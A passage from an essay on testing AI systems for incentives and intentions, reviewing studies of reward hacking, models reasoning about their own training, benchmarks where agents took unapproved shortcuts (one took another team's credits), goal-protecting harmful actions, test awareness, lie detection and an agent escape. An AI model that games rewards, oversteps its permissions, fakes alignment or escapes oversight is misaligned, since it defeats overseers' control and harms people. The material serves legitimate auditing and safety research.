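Adding a single line to the prompt during training, to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting, reduced the other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%. The model still engaged in reward hacking in more than 99% of cases.

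The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the researchers' hypothesis about why it helps to tell a model that cheating is allowed. They suggest that the model had learned from its earlier training on text that cheating and misalignment go together, so learning to cheat also made it more misaligned in other ways, and that telling it the cheating was allowed broke this connection. The post objects that a problem which requires a carefully worded prompt hasn't been fixed.

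That is a reasonable complaint about the remedy, but the comparison is still informative. The extra line did not change the rewards, including the reward for cheating, so a causal influence diagram of the training would show the same incentives with or without it. Yet the models behaved very differently afterwards. The cheating confirms the incentive analysis, but the analysis doesn't explain the sabotage because it doesn't cover what a model learns about itself from the behaviour that training rewards.

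In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, signs that cheating was acceptable led more agents to cheat. The results are compatible because permission can make a model more likely to cheat on the task at hand while making cheating less likely to spread to other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Reasoning about training

The incentive analysis assumes that training acts on a system from outside, but a model that knows about training might take it into account. Højmark and Newman (2026), writing for the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported such behaviour in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be reinforced and so become more likely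 later. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training.

A standard diagram does not represent this reasoning. The action affects the reward, the reward affects the weights and the weights affect later behaviour, but that behaviour isn't part of the reward for the present task. By the path criterion, there is therefore no instrumental control incentive on what future models will be like. A model that gave up reward to influence its own training would contradict the prediction that trained systems act to maximise their training reward.

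Højmark and Newman observed the reasoning in tests and say that the model factored it into how it should act, but they didn't establish that it had given up reward during training. For now, the incentive analysis doesn't cover their finding. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could allow a misaligned model to behave well in training so that training doesn't change its goals. Such a model's training record would match the incentive analysis and give no warning of what the model would do later.

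Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of habits learned during reinforcement learning, when models work out what a test is for and what it rewards. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming" and found that it had become elaborate in some scenarios by the end of training aimed at capabilities. The researchers then had trouble telling whether a model thought it was in training at all.

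A model that reasons about reward may also be wrong about it. In OpenAI's example, a model correctly recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the test rewards obedience. Such a model would seek reward and still do the opposite of what is rewarded. To predict its behaviour, an analyst would need a diagram of the model's beliefs about its training as well as one of the training itself.

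## How can a finished system be tested for an incentive?

An analyst who knows a system's objective and environment can look for incentives without running the system. A customer or regulator often knows neither, and can only give the system inputs and watch what it does. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for this situation. It tests for intention, which is closely related to the instrumental control incentive but concerns why a particular agent acted as it did.

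### What it means to intend an outcome

In their definition, which refines Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would rather leave the garage standing, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

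The definition of intention covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were already in the machine. The definition also covers agents that act for several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and none of these reasons would be enough alone. She intends all three outcomes but not the newsletter that comes with donating, because the definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that, if they happened anyway, would make keeping the money just as good.

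Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends its effect on a set of variables Y if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,U\,] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,U_{Y_\pi}\,]$$

and no smaller set has this property. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the variables in Y still turned out as they do under π. The full definition can hold Y fixed in some situations and not in others. This matters for a recommender whose users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. It gets a high score on those nights but doesn't intend to, because its choice of video made no difference.

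Both expectations depend on the agent's beliefs. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

An instrumental control incentive, by contrast, concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose through a variable, whatever any actual agent believes.

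### Making the outcome happen anyway

The test follows from the definition. The tester arranges for the outcome to happen whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's utility function.

Suppose a recommender chooses each user's morning post, and every user sees the same political post in the evening. Users click an apolitical morning post with probability 0.5 and a political one with probability 0.4, but seeing a political post in the morning polarises them by evening. Polarised users click the evening post with probability 0.8, and moderate users with probability 0.4.

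| Morning post | Total clicks normally | Total clicks if friends will polarise the user anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
| Political | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

The recommender normally shows the political post. If it switches to the apolitical one for users whose friends are certain to polarise them, the tester can conclude that it was trying to polarise people.

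This test would miss the original recommender, which shows a single post, because guaranteeing polarisation gives it no reason to switch. The reverse experiment, in which the tester keeps the user moderate whatever the recommender shows, catches it. It tests for Carey's subtractive intent, which he considers closer to an instrumental control incentive. Testers should run both experiments if they can.

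Ward and colleagues prove that their test agrees with their definition under two conditions. The agent must respond optimally to every change the tester makes, and it must keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. A robot that loses nothing by watering plants might keep watering them after learning that they will grow anyway. It would then violate the second condition, and the test would fail to detect that it intended the plants to grow.

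### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues applied the test to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player runs right to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the coin was directly in front of the agent instead, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route.

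They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical attention.

In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on once the user had said the word.

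The last demonstration gave a misleading result. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and GPT-4 did so. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user had that knowledge.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, in which case it resembled Louis. Or it may have understood all along and given more weight to avoiding harm once C-4 was mentioned. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge, so a better comparison would name C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user already knows how to make it.

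### Making a shortcut useless

*Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark from May 2026, uses this more careful kind of comparison. It gives language models seven computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall or saving a training run before a cost control ends it. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut. In the budget task, the shortcut is to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. A program inspects the state of the computer afterwards, so the score doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its actions.

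Each task comes in eight versions. Each of ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including 18 in which the rules allowed it.

| Change to the task | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Block the official procedure | +15.7 |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Make the rule against it vague | +4.8 |
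| Stress that success is critical | 0.0 |
| Add existential framing to the critical stakes | −0.5 |
| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

The last row comes closest to a test for intention. Models took the permitted shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped with the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't, which is good evidence that they took it because it was useful. Raising the stakes in the prompt had no such effect, so a tester who varied only the stakes would have learned little.

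When the official procedure was open, the models completed 98.9% of their tasks and seldom needed a shortcut, which they took in 4 of 210 runs. When the procedure was blocked, the shortcut was the only way to succeed. The models then took it in 37 of 210 runs, but still avoided it in more than four-fifths of runs. In the budget task, for example, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished.

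Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of runs and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18.

In 74 of the 83 cases that the researchers confirmed as deliberate shortcuts to complete the task, the model had tried the official procedure first. The transcripts don't suggest that the models were plotting against anyone.

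### When a low rate is not a refusal

GPT-5.5 clearly declined the shortcut in the budget task. In other tests, a model may cause little harm because it never reaches the choice. Jaipersaud and Creager distinguish declining to do harm from never reaching the choice in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (November 2026). They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in 252 situations where it could preserve a goal only by doing harm. Each situation paired one of 14 goals with one of 18 harms.

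In the simplest format, the model chose between two labelled answers, and the researchers read the probability of each from the network. They also asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe, and used its answers to place every goal and harm on a scale. The two scales together explained 56% of the variation in the model's choices in goal-harm conflicts not used in the fitting. The model was more likely to choose harm when the goal was more important and more likely to refuse when the harm was more severe, much as one would expect of a system that weighs what it stands to gain.

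With 94 of the conflicts written as fictional scenarios, the model chose harm in 47.8% of cases when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. The researchers then put the same conflicts into a simulated mailbox and varied how much information the model had to find.

| What the model has to find out | Runs that end in the harmful action |
|---|---|
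| Nothing, because the messages are open and the prompt states that only the harm will save the goal | 45.3% |
| Which action will save the goal, with the messages open | 25.4% |
| Which action will save the goal, after finding the messages | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate is the share of runs that reach a decision multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model usually refuses. In the hardest version, 84% of runs ended in neither harm nor refusal, and roughly one in six of the rest were harmful. A model with the same preferences that was better at reading its mail could therefore do considerably more harm.

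The experiment doesn't fully test for intention, because in every conflict the model can save the goal only by doing harm. A version in which the goal was already safe would show whether the model did harm for the sake of the goal. The mailbox figures also depend on a language model's labels for the runs. An author who checked 30 of the labels agreed with 25.

### A different goal or a mistaken belief?

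An agent can also fail to act on a goal because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) tried to distinguish this kind of error from the lack of a goal by looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, find its way through text versions of small mazes.

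When a maze had a locked door blocking the way and a key to open it, the agent always collected the key. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a maze had two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. The agent therefore collected the key mainly to open the door, but not only for that reason. The researchers suspect that it had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. A tester who saw only the mazes without doors might have concluded that the agent had a goal of collecting keys.

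To find out how the agent represented the maze, the researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The decoded maps were about 70% accurate. They placed the agent and the exit roughly correctly but were poor at showing walls. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the maze and not from pursuing a different goal. Some of this agreement will be due to chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good.

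This approach could help with cases like the C-4 translation, where the explanation depends on what the model had recognised. But a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When Arghal and colleagues altered the agent's internal activity, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they haven't established that the agent uses the decoded map.

### Can a test show that an incentive is absent?

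Behaviour alone can't show whether a finished system has an incentive, because an incentive depends on the objective and the environment, and exists even if the system has not yet learned to act on it. For example, a recommender may have a strong incentive to polarise users even if it has never shown anyone a political post. A test can show at most that a system rarely acts on an incentive in the situations tested.

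Supporting even this limited claim takes many runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, but a model that took shortcuts in 1.8% of runs would have about a 5% chance of the same result. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a shortcut. An agent with that shortcut rate that handled a million tasks a day would average 100 shortcuts a day.

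More repetitions don't help if the tasks are the wrong ones. Three of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* produced 73 of the 86 cases. A benchmark with only the other four would have given a rate of 1.4%.

The model may also recognise the test. In 11 of 1,680 runs, the researchers found that a model clearly wrote that it might be in a test, and in ten of these it didn't take the shortcut. In one transcript, Gemini Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." The share is small, but the search could find only suspicions that models wrote down. Good behaviour under test is even weaker evidence when a model reasons about how its actions in training will shape later models, as GLM-5.3 occasionally did.

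*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. An auditor could start from the hypothesis that a system takes a shortcut equally often whether or not the shortcut is useful. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that the system responds to the incentive, but failing to reject it may only mean that there were too few runs. An auditor who wants to give reassurance should instead report the largest difference consistent with the data and name the tasks it covers.

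A causal diagram can rule out an incentive by showing that the necessary path is missing, which observing behaviour can't do. But the result holds only for the objective in the diagram. For a finished model, the diagram would have to show what the model has learned to pursue, which is what the auditor is trying to find out.

### What auditors would need

Carey's thesis lists *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, among the proposals to use incentive concepts in safety audits. The framework, which the safety organisation Apollo Research first published in 2023, is causal in a broader sense. It traces the effects of AI systems on the world back through the systems' behaviour, abilities and training to the institutions that govern them, with audits at each stage.

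Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. One success proves an ability, but evidence about a tendency has to come from a representative sample of an enormous number of possible situations. They also warn that behavioural tests can't conclusively show that an ability is absent. They want auditors to study the internal workings of models too, though they considered the methods for doing so immature.

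Researchers disagree about how much access this requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the ability to query a model as the minimum. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the benefit of extra access. In one experiment, they trained small networks to detect lies by four language models and scored the networks from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection).

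| What the lie detector had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outputs only, 3,000 examples | 0.90 |
| Outputs and one internal layer, 100 examples | 0.92 |
| Outputs and one internal layer, 3,000 examples | 0.98 |

A little internal access therefore helped more than thirty times as much data. But the detectors had learned from only one type of lie, told on instruction. With full access and the most data, they scored 0.99 on that type and only 0.67 on types they hadn't seen, and extra data often lowered the second score. An auditor who trained a detector on staged cases of manipulation could expect a similar drop on real ones.

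Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not.

For incentives in particular, I think the training records may be the most valuable thing an auditor could ask for. They would show what the developer rewarded and how it chose which version to release, including any outer loop that could bring back an incentive the main training had removed. The auditor could then draw the causal diagram and see which incentives to test for. Sharkey and colleagues' framework allows for this because it includes audits of training design. The auditor would also need to run the system thousands of times and to control its surroundings, so as to guarantee an outcome or make a shortcut useless without changing anything else.

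Outside investigators may not have enough access to run the behavioural tests described here. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, according to Goyal and colleagues. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they could not have run such tests on it.
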